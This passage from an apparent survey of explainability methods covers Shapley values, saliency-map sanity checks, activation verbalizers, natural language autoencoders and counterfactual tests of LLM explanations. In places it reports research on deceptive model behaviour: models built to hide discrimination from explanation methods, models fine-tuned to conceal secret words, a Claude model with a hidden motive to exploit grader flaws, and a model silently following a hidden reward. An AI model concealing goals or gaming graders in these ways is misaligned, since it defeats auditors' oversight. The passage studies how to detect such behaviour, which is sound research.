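The main objection to the interventional method is that it runs the model on impossible people. If it fixes one applicant's age at 20 and draws years of employment from everyone else, it will sometimes ask the model about a 20-year-old who has worked for 30 years. The model never met such a case in training, so its output there could be almost anything. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) makes this case against the interventional approach and offers two ways to estimate Shapley values from realistic inputs only. (The *data manifold* is the region of possible inputs where real cases lie.)

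*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes how two models can give the same outputs on every realistic input and still get very different interventional values, because their outputs differ on inputs that never occur. A dishonest company can exploit this. Slack and colleagues devised an attack in 2020 in which a model bases its decisions about real people entirely on a sensitive feature such as race, but behaves differently on the artificial mixtures that the interventional method feeds it, so the sensitive feature gets no credit.

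Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, go further and say that assuming independent features can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because they measure accuracy against the observational values, which they treat as the true ones. In the loan example, an attribution of zero for postcode is exactly right for the bank's formulas, but would count as an error of 0.4 when measured this way.

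The dishonest model is a much better objection because it shows that "what the model does" can mean what it does with every possible form or only with the forms people actually send, and interventional values mix the two. But switching to observational values wouldn't let an auditor catch the company, because those values can be nonzero for race whether or not the model uses it. A nonzero interventional value, if computed exactly, still shows that the model uses the feature somewhere, but a value of zero proves very little.

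### True to the model or true to the data

In 2020, Chen and colleagues proposed, as a compromise, that interventional values are *true to the model* and observational values are *true to the data*, so the choice between them depends on what the user wants to explain. They supported this with three examples.

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues used health records of 25,535 Americans to train a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). The interventional method gave BMI no credit. The observational method gave it some, and gave the other features less credit than they received when BMI was also left out of the explanation. A model can discriminate through proxies for a sensitive feature that its developers removed. Chen and colleagues think observational values could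 reveal the connection between the proxies and the removed feature, though they admit that a simple check of correlations could too.

For the bank case, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with the population average, one after another in ranked order. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster.

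The interventional method could hardly have lost, because the model was a logistic regression, whose log odds are linear in the features. Setting a feature to its average therefore changes the log odds by exactly the weight times the distance from the average, which is the feature's interventional value. The experiment confirms that these values predict what happens when someone edits the form, though this already followed from the algebra.

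The observational method did better in the third test, on leukaemia. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response by adding up 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a *Lasso* model, which tends to select a few features from each group of correlated ones and ignore the rest. If the model selects the wrong gene from a group, the interventional method gives no credit to the right one. The observational method spreads credit across the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

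However, interventional values for an *Elastic Net*, a linear model that itself spreads weight across correlated features, did about as well as observational values had done for the Lasso. Training the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation took six hours. For a biologist, then, changing the model may be better than changing the attribution method.

The truce did not end the dispute. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already argued that such explanations generally fail to serve their purpose and suit only narrow settings. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) looked for a compromise. New variants kept appearing, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argued that measures of feature importance need causal context.

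*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), treats the disagreement as permanent. The interventional and observational versions agree in general only when the features are independent, and the survey concludes that every attribution method depends on assumptions. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. They want researchers to report their choices on a ten-item checklist.

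A checklist would help, but the applicant's case is not a matter of preference, because she asked about this bank's model and 0.4 for postcode is a wrong answer to that question. Sarpong and Commey also say that most attribution methods become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. That is true of causes among borrowers, but Janzing and colleagues showed that the interventional method needs no such assumptions for causes within the model.

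### Pictures that survive the loss of the model

With images, an attribution can fail in a cruder way, by describing only the input. A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for an image, usually a picture in which brighter pixels count as more important to the network's decision. If a network labels a photograph "bird" and the map shows the bird's outline, the outline may appear only because it is in the photograph, so the map alone isn't enough to conclude that the network recognised the bird by its outline.

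In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In their *randomised-weights test*, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map for the same image after each step. A map that looks the same after all the trained weights have been replaced can't be showing what the network learned.

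The plain gradient, which measures how quickly the score changes as each pixel changes, passed the test. *Guided backpropagation* also computes the gradient, but it discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. It failed because its maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were randomized.

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. On a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights. But the signs of the attributions, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, were scrambled almost at once. The attributions did depend on the model, but a viewer who saw only their sizes could easily miss this.

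The digit's shape survives because the gradient is multiplied by the input. In the loan model, the same multiplication gives an applicant with an income of 0 an attribution of 0 for income, whatever the weight is. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the background pixels are all 0, so any map that multiplies by the pixel values has an empty background and a digit-shaped foreground, even if the gradient is pure noise.

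Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. These networks got over 95% of the training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. The guided backpropagation maps still highlighted most of the digit in each image, and an analyst could have mistaken the Integrated Gradients maps for those of a properly trained network.

Their most telling comparison was with an *edge detector*, a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no training data and has no access to the network, yet its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. The edge detector describes only the image, just as the clerk describes an applicant from her form without having seen the bank's formulas.

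### Objections to the randomised-weights test

In this test, the trained and random networks could produce similar maps because both maps are correct. If a digit is the only thing in an image, the trained network ought to respond to it, and the random network may too, since everything else is blank. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) describe this as confounding, because the choice of task affects both what the network learns and which images the researchers test it on.

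They designed tasks in which a trained network has to use different parts of the image from those a random network responds to. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the espresso. The guided backpropagation map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while the map for a random network highlighted both. In another task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and again the maps for the trained and random networks clearly differed.

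These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but they are less useful to someone with an ordinary photograph of a bird. If a trained network and a random one would produce the same map of the photograph, the map may be correct, but the viewer can't use it to tell which network she has. The letter about income had the same weakness, since it was true both at the first bank and at the one that refuses everyone over 60.

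Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomised-weights test disagreed with a test that blurs parts of an image to see which ones affect the output. Guided backpropagation identified those parts better than the gradient methods that had beaten it in the randomised-weights test. They offer two reasons for the disagreement.

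One problem is that the test gives high scores to maps that change a lot, and a method that outputs random dots produces a completely different map every time. Binder and colleagues prove that uncorrelated noise gets close to the best possible score on a common measure of image similarity. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which may be part of why they did so well.

The other is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In networks with *skip connections*, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may hardly affect the output. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change. It is a weaker objection to the original result for guided backpropagation, because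 those maps hardly changed even when every layer was random.

Both critiques object to treating the test as a sufficient criterion, not to the principle behind it. Yona and Greenfeld say explicitly that nobody should explain a model with a method that is independent of it, and Binder and colleagues don't dispute that good attributions should be sensitive to the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still treats the test as sufficient. It runs the test on a new image model, finds that the maps change when the weights do, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That doesn't follow, since maps of random dots would have changed too.

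### What the impossibility theorems assume

An attribution can depend on the model in all the right ways and still not tell users what they want to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed a little. For instance, would a slightly higher income help or hurt? They prove that, under certain assumptions, a whole class of attribution methods can't reliably answer this any better than a coin toss. The main theorem assumes that:

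- The method is *complete*, so the attributions add up to the difference between this output and the average output for the baseline.
- The method is *linear*. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone.
- The features vary continuously near the case in question, and the baseline includes cases outside that neighbourhood.
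- The model could be any of a rich class of functions, including ones made of straight pieces that behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Interventional Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Observational Shapley values are not linear in this sense when features are correlated. In the loan example, the margin is a sum of separate functions and postcode's function is zero, yet postcode gets 0.4. So the theorem applies to the method that treated postcode correctly.

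The loan example shows how the proof works. We compare our applicant with somebody of average income. The bank's margin is 0.5 at an income of −0.5 and −0.5 at an income of 0, so income gets an attribution of 1.0. Suppose a second model's margin rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as income goes from −0.7 to −0.3, then falls to −0.5 at an income of 0. Its margin at −0.5 is also 0.5, so income again gets 1.0. A small raise would bring the applicant closer to approval under the bank's model but push her further away under the second. She can't tell from the attribution which situation she is in, because it is the same for both models.

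The theorem concerns the worst case. Any rule that infers a model's local behaviour from its attributions will fail for some models in the class. This is more serious than the omissions expected of any short summary, because Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any two local behaviours a user might want to tell apart, there are models that differ in exactly that respect and have the same attribution.

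They also looked at cases other than the worst one. For one very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for the effect between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. On almost all of them, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were little better than guessing at telling the direction of a feature's effect, or whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

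The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete and which perfectly answers questions about sufficiently small changes. It doesn't apply to linear models either, because the attributions recover their behaviour exactly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for the opposite situation, very simple functions of correlated features, and recommends attributing outputs to groups of features instead. In the loan example, income and postcode together get 1.0 under either Shapley method, but this doesn't show which of them the model uses.

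The attributions are still true, because income accounts for the whole difference between our applicant and the average one under both models above. The mistake is to treat this explanation of why her result differs from the average as a prediction of what would happen if her income changed.

For the second question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs, which can take many runs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect, without false alarms, over 90% of cases where a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. This estimate assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. Answering the applicant's question took only one run, in which the model approved her with a higher income.

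## When a description of a model's internal state only repeats its input

Feature attributions are lists of numbers, and most people would rather read a sentence. Several research groups have therefore built *verbalizers*, language models that take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. A researcher can ask "What is the assistant's tone?" about those activations without showing the verbalizer any of the original input text. Because activations depend on the input as well as the model, the answer may only repeat what anyone could have learned by reading the text, even though it seems to come from inside the model.

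*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines *privileged information* as information available from a model's internal states but not from its input or by questioning the model from outside. Being privileged is a stricter requirement than being about the model. The weight on income is a fact about the bank's model, but an outsider could work it out by submitting enough forms, so it isn't privileged. A better example of privileged information is a secret that a language model has learned and won't reveal when asked.

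### How a verbalizer works

Researchers call the model under study the *target*. Patchscopes, a method that Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues published in 2024, works like this:

1. The target reads a text, and the researcher saves its activation at one layer for the last token.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the verbalizer, either a question ("What is the name of the city?") or an unfinished sentence ("The name of the city is").
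3. While the verbalizer processes this prompt, the researcher overwrites one of its own activations with the saved one.
4. The verbalizer continues the text, and the continuation counts as the description.

If the verbalizer is a copy of the target, it needs no training, since its layers already handle vectors of this kind. Otherwise, the researcher first has to fit a conversion from one model's vectors to the other's. The usual procedure inserts the activation into each layer of the verbalizer separately and collects an answer each time. Evaluations are generally generous, counting the method as right if any of these answers is right.

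*Latent Interpretation Tuning* (LIT), by Alexander Pan and colleagues, trains the verbalizer instead. It feeds the activations for every token at one layer into the verbalizer's first layer, along with a question, and adjusts the verbalizer's weights until it answers correctly. The trained verbalizer then gives a single answer to each new question. According to *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the training set, LatentQA, contains conversations in which an assistant is told to behave in a certain way, such as like a pirate, and questions about that behaviour.

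Training a verbalizer like this requires correct answers. In LatentQA, these answers come from the instructions given to the assistant, which are part of the target model's input. A verbalizer could therefore do well in training just by learning to recover text from that input.

### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues tested both methods on a benchmark from earlier verbalizer research. Each question gives a subject and asks for a related fact, such as the currency of the United States, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in the first 20 tokens.

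They added an *input-only baseline*, in which an ordinary copy of the same model gets the text and the question but no activations. This is the clerk with the application form and no access to the bank's formulas. The average scores over six categories of question were:

| Model | Text alone | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

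If these questions required privileged information, the baseline should have done much worse than the verbalizers. On average, neither verbalizer beat it.

The averages hide differences between kinds of fact. On Llama 3, LIT scored higher than the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but lower on the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58). Even its higher scores are weak evidence of privileged information, because LIT's training also teaches short answers, and an untrained model may use up its 20 tokens before it answers.

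The answer "dollar" could have come from either the target or the verbalizer, because both have learned that Americans pay in dollars. A high score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer has extracted any information about the target, though this does not prove that the verbalizers were only reading text.

Using two different models would make it easier to tell which model the facts in the answers came from. Li and colleagues tried this by having Ministral describe Llama 3's activations, but it hardly worked. LIT's score for currencies fell from 0.79 to 0, and its best score in any category was 0.20.

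### Rebuilding the text from the activation

The baseline gets the text and a verbalizer does not, which is arguably an unfair advantage unless the text can be worked out from the activations. In the loan model, it can be worked out easily.

We can treat the model's three scores as its activation. Our applicant scores 1.0 for approval, 1.5 for referral and 0.8 for refusal. The referral score is history plus 0.5, so her history must be 1. With that history, the approval score is 2 × income + 1 + 1, so her income must be −0.5. The refusal score equals her debt, so her debt is 0.8. Someone who knows the formulas can therefore recover her whole form from the scores alone. They could then report that her income is below average, which is true but doesn't explain how the bank uses it.

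This fails for income at the zero-weight bank because none of the scores depend on income. So a verbalizer that can recover an entry shows only that the model hasn't discarded it. Li and colleagues say the same of the benchmark, which can show whether the network loses information about the input but not what the network adds.

To test whether *text inversion* could account for the verbalizers' scores, the researchers trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from Llama 3's activations. They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama 3 that had no access to the activations. When the separate model had the activations for every token, this two-step procedure averaged 0.64, the same as LIT.

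A single activation contains less of the text, so the text rebuilt from it was worse. Inversion then matched Patchscopes in about half the categories and scored well below it in the others. On constellations, inversion scored at most 0.09, while Patchscopes scored 0.28. But Patchscopes could use an answer from any layer. When it was limited to one layer, as inversion was, it scored between 0.06 and 0.16, and inversion usually scored higher.

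In Li and colleagues' results, LIT scored 0.83 on athletes' sports from a single layer, compared with 0.76 for text inversion. This contradicts their claim that inversion always scores higher when both methods use a single layer. Their experiment shows that inversion could explain most of LIT's performance, but LIT may work in some other way.

### Facts that only one model has learned

A better test needs facts that are in the target's weights but not in the text or the verbalizer's weights. Li and colleagues created such facts by inventing people. Each person in their dataset, PersonaQA, has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They *fine-tuned* the target (trained it further) on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The verbalizer then had to state a person's attributes from the target's activations.

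In the first version of the dataset, people's attributes fit their names, so a name typical of a country goes with that country and its food. The verbalizer LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target model on the shuffled data, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers fit the original attributes better than the ones the new target had learned, because it was guessing from people's names.

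In the third version, both the names and the attributes are made up. Li and colleagues varied which of the two models had learned the facts. The table gives averages over the six attributes, which I have left as fractions correct:

| Which model had learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The bottom row is the most damaging because the target had no information about these people, so a faithful description of its activations couldn't have included their favourite foods. The verbalizers named foods anyway, and were right as often as when the target had the facts. The last two rows come from a version with at most ten possible values per attribute, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but even those guesses came from the verbalizer's training.

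The zeros in the top row are less conclusive, because they are evidence against a verbalizer only if the activations contained the facts. The fine-tuned target could state the facts when asked, but it may not retrieve somebody's favourite food until it processes a question about food, and the verbalizer received only activations from before that point. Li and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, on the version with fewer attributes. The probe averaged 0.25, about the same as LIT, so the activations may have contained little information about the attributes.

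They also acknowledge that they mostly tested question answering, used models with about eight billion weights, and trained inverters for only a couple of layers. Larger models might behave differently. They still think verbalizers are promising, and suggest testing them on questions that the verbalizer and the target model would answer differently given the same input. If the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them.

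### Training oracles on more varied tasks

Karvonen and colleagues responded by training verbalizers, their *activation oracles*, on a much wider range of tasks. The training set of about a million examples includes the LatentQA conversations, yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which the oracle predicts the words just before or after the ones whose activations it receives.

They trained each oracle only on activations from an original model, then used it to examine fine-tuned copies of that model, so the facts added by fine-tuning were in neither the text nor the oracle's weights, as in the top row of the table. On their own version of PersonaQA with shuffled attributes, the oracles for three open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 answered correctly 35% of the time.

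They also tested the oracles on 20 models, each trained to help a user guess a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique for looking inside the model.

So verbalizers can convey something that isn't in the text, but unreliably. Karvonen and colleagues concede that the oracles usually answer even when they have little information. An auditor who doesn't already know the secret word can't easily tell which fifth of the answers are right. Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of secret, and on one of them a prompting trick, such as having the model finish "The secret is", did better than the oracle, and a secret that can be extracted this way isn't privileged.

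Text inversion is still a problem for these oracles. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) sorts wrong answers by type and finds that some only copy a word from the target's prompt, such as "password". It equates this copying with the text reconstruction that Jakkli and colleagues described earlier in 2026.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes testing whether an oracle's answers differ when it is given activations from the same words in different contexts. An oracle that passes must be using something other than those words. However, the earlier context is also part of the input, and the activations carry traces of it, so an oracle could pass by recovering more of the text.

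Another approach compares a model that explains its own computations with one that explains another model's. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a different team also cited as Li and colleagues (2025) found that models explain their own computations better, and concluded that they have privileged access to them. If explainers only read the input, they should do equally well on either model. But a model explaining itself also has the same knowledge as the model it explains, which was enough to produce right answers in PersonaQA, and it may find vectors in its own format easier to read. The result is encouraging, but the comparison needs controls for shared knowledge and vector format.

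### Checking a description by turning it back into an activation

Oracles can learn only from questions with known answers, and usually nobody knows what an activation contains. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes how to get around this by training a second model to rebuild the activation from the description, then measuring how close the result is to the original.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target. The *activation verbalizer* receives a single activation **h** and writes a description z. The *activation reconstructor*, which keeps only the target's layers up to the one that produced **h**, reads z and returns a vector **ĥ**. The verbalizer's reward is

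r = −‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²

so it does best when the reconstruction is closest to the original. The verbalizer learns by trial and error which descriptions earn a higher reward, while the reconstructor learns directly from the true activations.

They measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*, where **h̄** is the average activation and E stands for an average over many activations:

FVE = 1 − E‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² / E‖**h** − **h̄**‖²

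Always returning the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the description to be readable, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, so the verbalizer begins by learning to describe the input. This first stage gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

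The reward might do little to change this. The reconstructor starts out as part of the target, so it can in principle recompute an activation from a description of the input. Suppose the loan model had an autoencoder and the verbalizer wrote "income −0.5, history 1, debt 0.8". A reconstructor with the bank's formulas would return 1.0, 1.5 and 0.8. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description contains no information about how the bank decides.

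Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this danger input inversion. They report that descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the input, though this isn't the predominant pattern. Descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and many of the input texts are longer, so a description can't always copy its input in full, but it can still summarise it.

They also say that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five of their main evaluations. They use these evaluations only to compare autoencoders with one another. The rise in scores during training therefore doesn't show that the descriptions contain privileged information.

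The descriptions also include false claims about the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes are right more often than claims about details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

### From a rabbit to a mouse

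Some evidence comes from changing a description and seeing what happens to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they subtracted the original's from the edited one's to get a direction **Δ**. They then added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break:

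**h** → **h** + α‖**h**‖ **Δ**/‖**Δ**‖

Here α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the lines were strange.

The result shows that the activation at the line break affects the rhyme and that the reconstructor can turn the edited words into a push in roughly the right direction. But, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the push might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere.

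The result of a second experiment is harder to dismiss as a push towards certain words. A user asks for an odd number, but the instructions contain a line of code that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions, which reversed only the claim about the reward, and steered the model in the same way as before. This made odd numbers much more common, and had a larger effect than a random push. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment on the public version of the model.

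### Changing the weights and keeping the text

Both experiments used information that was in the prompt or easily inferred from it. To rule out text inversion, a test should keep the prompt the same and change the model. This resembles the randomised-weights test for saliency maps, except that fine-tuning adds something specific for the description to reveal.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran such a test on three fine-tuned copies of each of four open models. The copies had learned to conceal the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". All three copies received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The verbalizers had learned only from the original models' activations.

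At tokens where the text was the same for all three copies, the descriptions named the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because it would give the same answer for all three copies. The verbalizer's own knowledge can't explain it either, because the same verbalizer described all three copies.

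This is the best evidence that descriptions can be about the model, but it comes from an unusually favourable case. Each copy was fine-tuned to hide and hint at a single word, and real models rarely have one hidden fact that so strongly affects everything they write. Even so, most descriptions didn't mention the word. Torrielli and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Bowkis and Africa, which found that descriptions at arbitrarily chosen tokens are about the format of the nearby text.

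Researchers can remove much of the input before writing the description. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) run an original model and its fine-tuned copy on the same text, subtract one activation from the other and give the verbalizer the difference. The subtraction cancels whatever the two models compute alike, just as subtracting the approval score from the referral score cancelled history. The researchers recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested, even though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained the verbalizers only on single activations.

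The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, when there was no conversation to summarise. On the harder task of recognising models with a broader tendency to give harmful advice, the method beat a comparison of the models' outputs but did not beat the best existing techniques for comparing models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. From documents about a fictitious Oxford study, the model had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that grades its answers. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, even though its training data contained none of those documents. This is impressive but harder to interpret, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model and so had already learned about the study. The auditor still got a correct lead, but we can't tell how much of it came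 from the activations, a problem the secret-word tests don't have.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even a description that depends on the model could be wrong about what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction score can't detect this kind of error.

Their example describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part *identifies* the state, and the second *characterises* it by saying what it does. The reconstructor needs only enough information to find the right vector, so if the first part provides that, the second can be false without making the reconstruction worse.

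We can see this with the loan model's imaginary autoencoder. The description "Income −0.5, history 1, debt 0.8, referred because of her debts" reconstructs the scores perfectly, even though the reason it gives is false. Replacing "debts" with "income" makes the reason true but doesn't improve the reconstruction, because the numbers alone are enough to recover the scores.

In a real network, changing the second part would usually move the reconstructed vector a little. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the score then depends on whether the words move the vector closer to the target, which a false claim can also do.

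In the original paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. They conclude that the reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones, but only weakly. Šekrst and Geld reply that we should expect this if only closeness to the text matters, because true claims tend to be closest to it. They add that all the deleted claims were about the input, so the test gives no evidence about claims concerning the model's reasoning. Both replies seem right to me, and the steady rate of false claims during training supports the first.

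*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests the distinction more directly. A monitoring model first matched descriptions to activations perfectly in line-ups with eight distractors. It then had to tell a true description from a fluent alternative containing one false claim. It scored 0.602 (95% interval 0.471 to 0.728), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. There may be a signal of truth here, but it is much weaker than the one that identifies the activation.

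Training longer doesn't reliably help either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled the model, or show that the model was fabricating something. All the scores improved early in training, but some later fell. They also found a way to reduce false claims and, separately, extended the method to use activations from several layers and tokens.

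The rhyme experiment is harder for Šekrst and Geld to accommodate. The description suggested that the line would end with "rabbit", which is a claim about what the activation does, and changing that claim often changed the ending. They respond that "rabbit" and "mouse" refer to different regions of the possible activations, so replacing one word with the other shows only that the words name a state. Steering the model and looking at its output is a separate test from reconstruction, and that test established what the state does.

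I think this is a fair defence of their claim about the score, but it doesn't make the descriptions mere labels. Here, a description suggested what the activation was for, and an independent test supported it. Šekrst and Geld also object that the reward experiment can't show whether the model has a "belief" about rewards or just a representation of its instructions. That matters for claims about the model's mind, but to explain why the model chose an even number, it is enough that the activation carries information about the reward and affects the choice.

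The objection is stronger when nobody can test a description independently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. But one of their main uses for the tool is to find out whether a model privately suspects it is being tested, and there is no record of a model's suspicions to check the descriptions against.

Descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never raised the subject in its answers. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower how often descriptions mentioned testing. Both results are consistent with a verbalizer that only detects when a text looks like a test, as any reader might. The third check is stronger. Adding a vector for "being tested" to the model's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations where the researchers tried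 it, and subtracting the vector lowered the rate. The descriptions evidently respond to something in the activations, but as Šekrst and Geld say, it could be a representation of how artificial the prompt is rather than a belief about being tested.

Šekrst and Geld propose putting the two parts of a description in separate fields, so that readers can see which one the reconstruction score supports. They also suggest a test of the second part that takes little effort. An auditor edits a claim about what the activation does and checks whether the reconstructed vector changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim, and the auditor marks it as unverified. If it does, she can add the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

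## Testing whether the stated causes are the model's causes

If a model gave an output "because of C", changing C should change the output or at least make it less likely. The bank's letter about debts failed this test, since the model would still have referred the applicant if the debt had been 0. Nobody can check a large language model by arithmetic like this, so researchers change C in the input or in the model's activations and run the model again.

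### Editing the question

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

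An explanation that cites some factors implies that the others didn't matter. Matton and colleagues turn this into a test:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the *concepts* in a question, such as the candidates' ages.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else the same.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
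4. The *causal effect* of a concept is how far the answers shift when it changes.
5. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that cite the concept as a reason.
6. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two effects across the concepts in the question.

If P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and P′(y) its probability after the change, the shift in step 4 is

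D = Σ<sub>y</sub> P′(y) log (P′(y) / P(y))

averaged over the different changes to that concept. It is zero if the change makes no difference. Since a question has only a few concepts, the researchers also use a statistical model that pools evidence from similar concepts in other questions.

They used 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The scores, with 90% credible intervals, were:

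| Model | Social bias | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but individual questions are still informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing and never their wealth, although their actions had an effect of 0.03 and their wealth had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help.

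GPT-4o's explanation for its first answer was that the question was ambiguous. That can't be the whole reason, because the question was just as ambiguous without the mention of the men's wealth. Matton and colleagues suspect safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful judgements.

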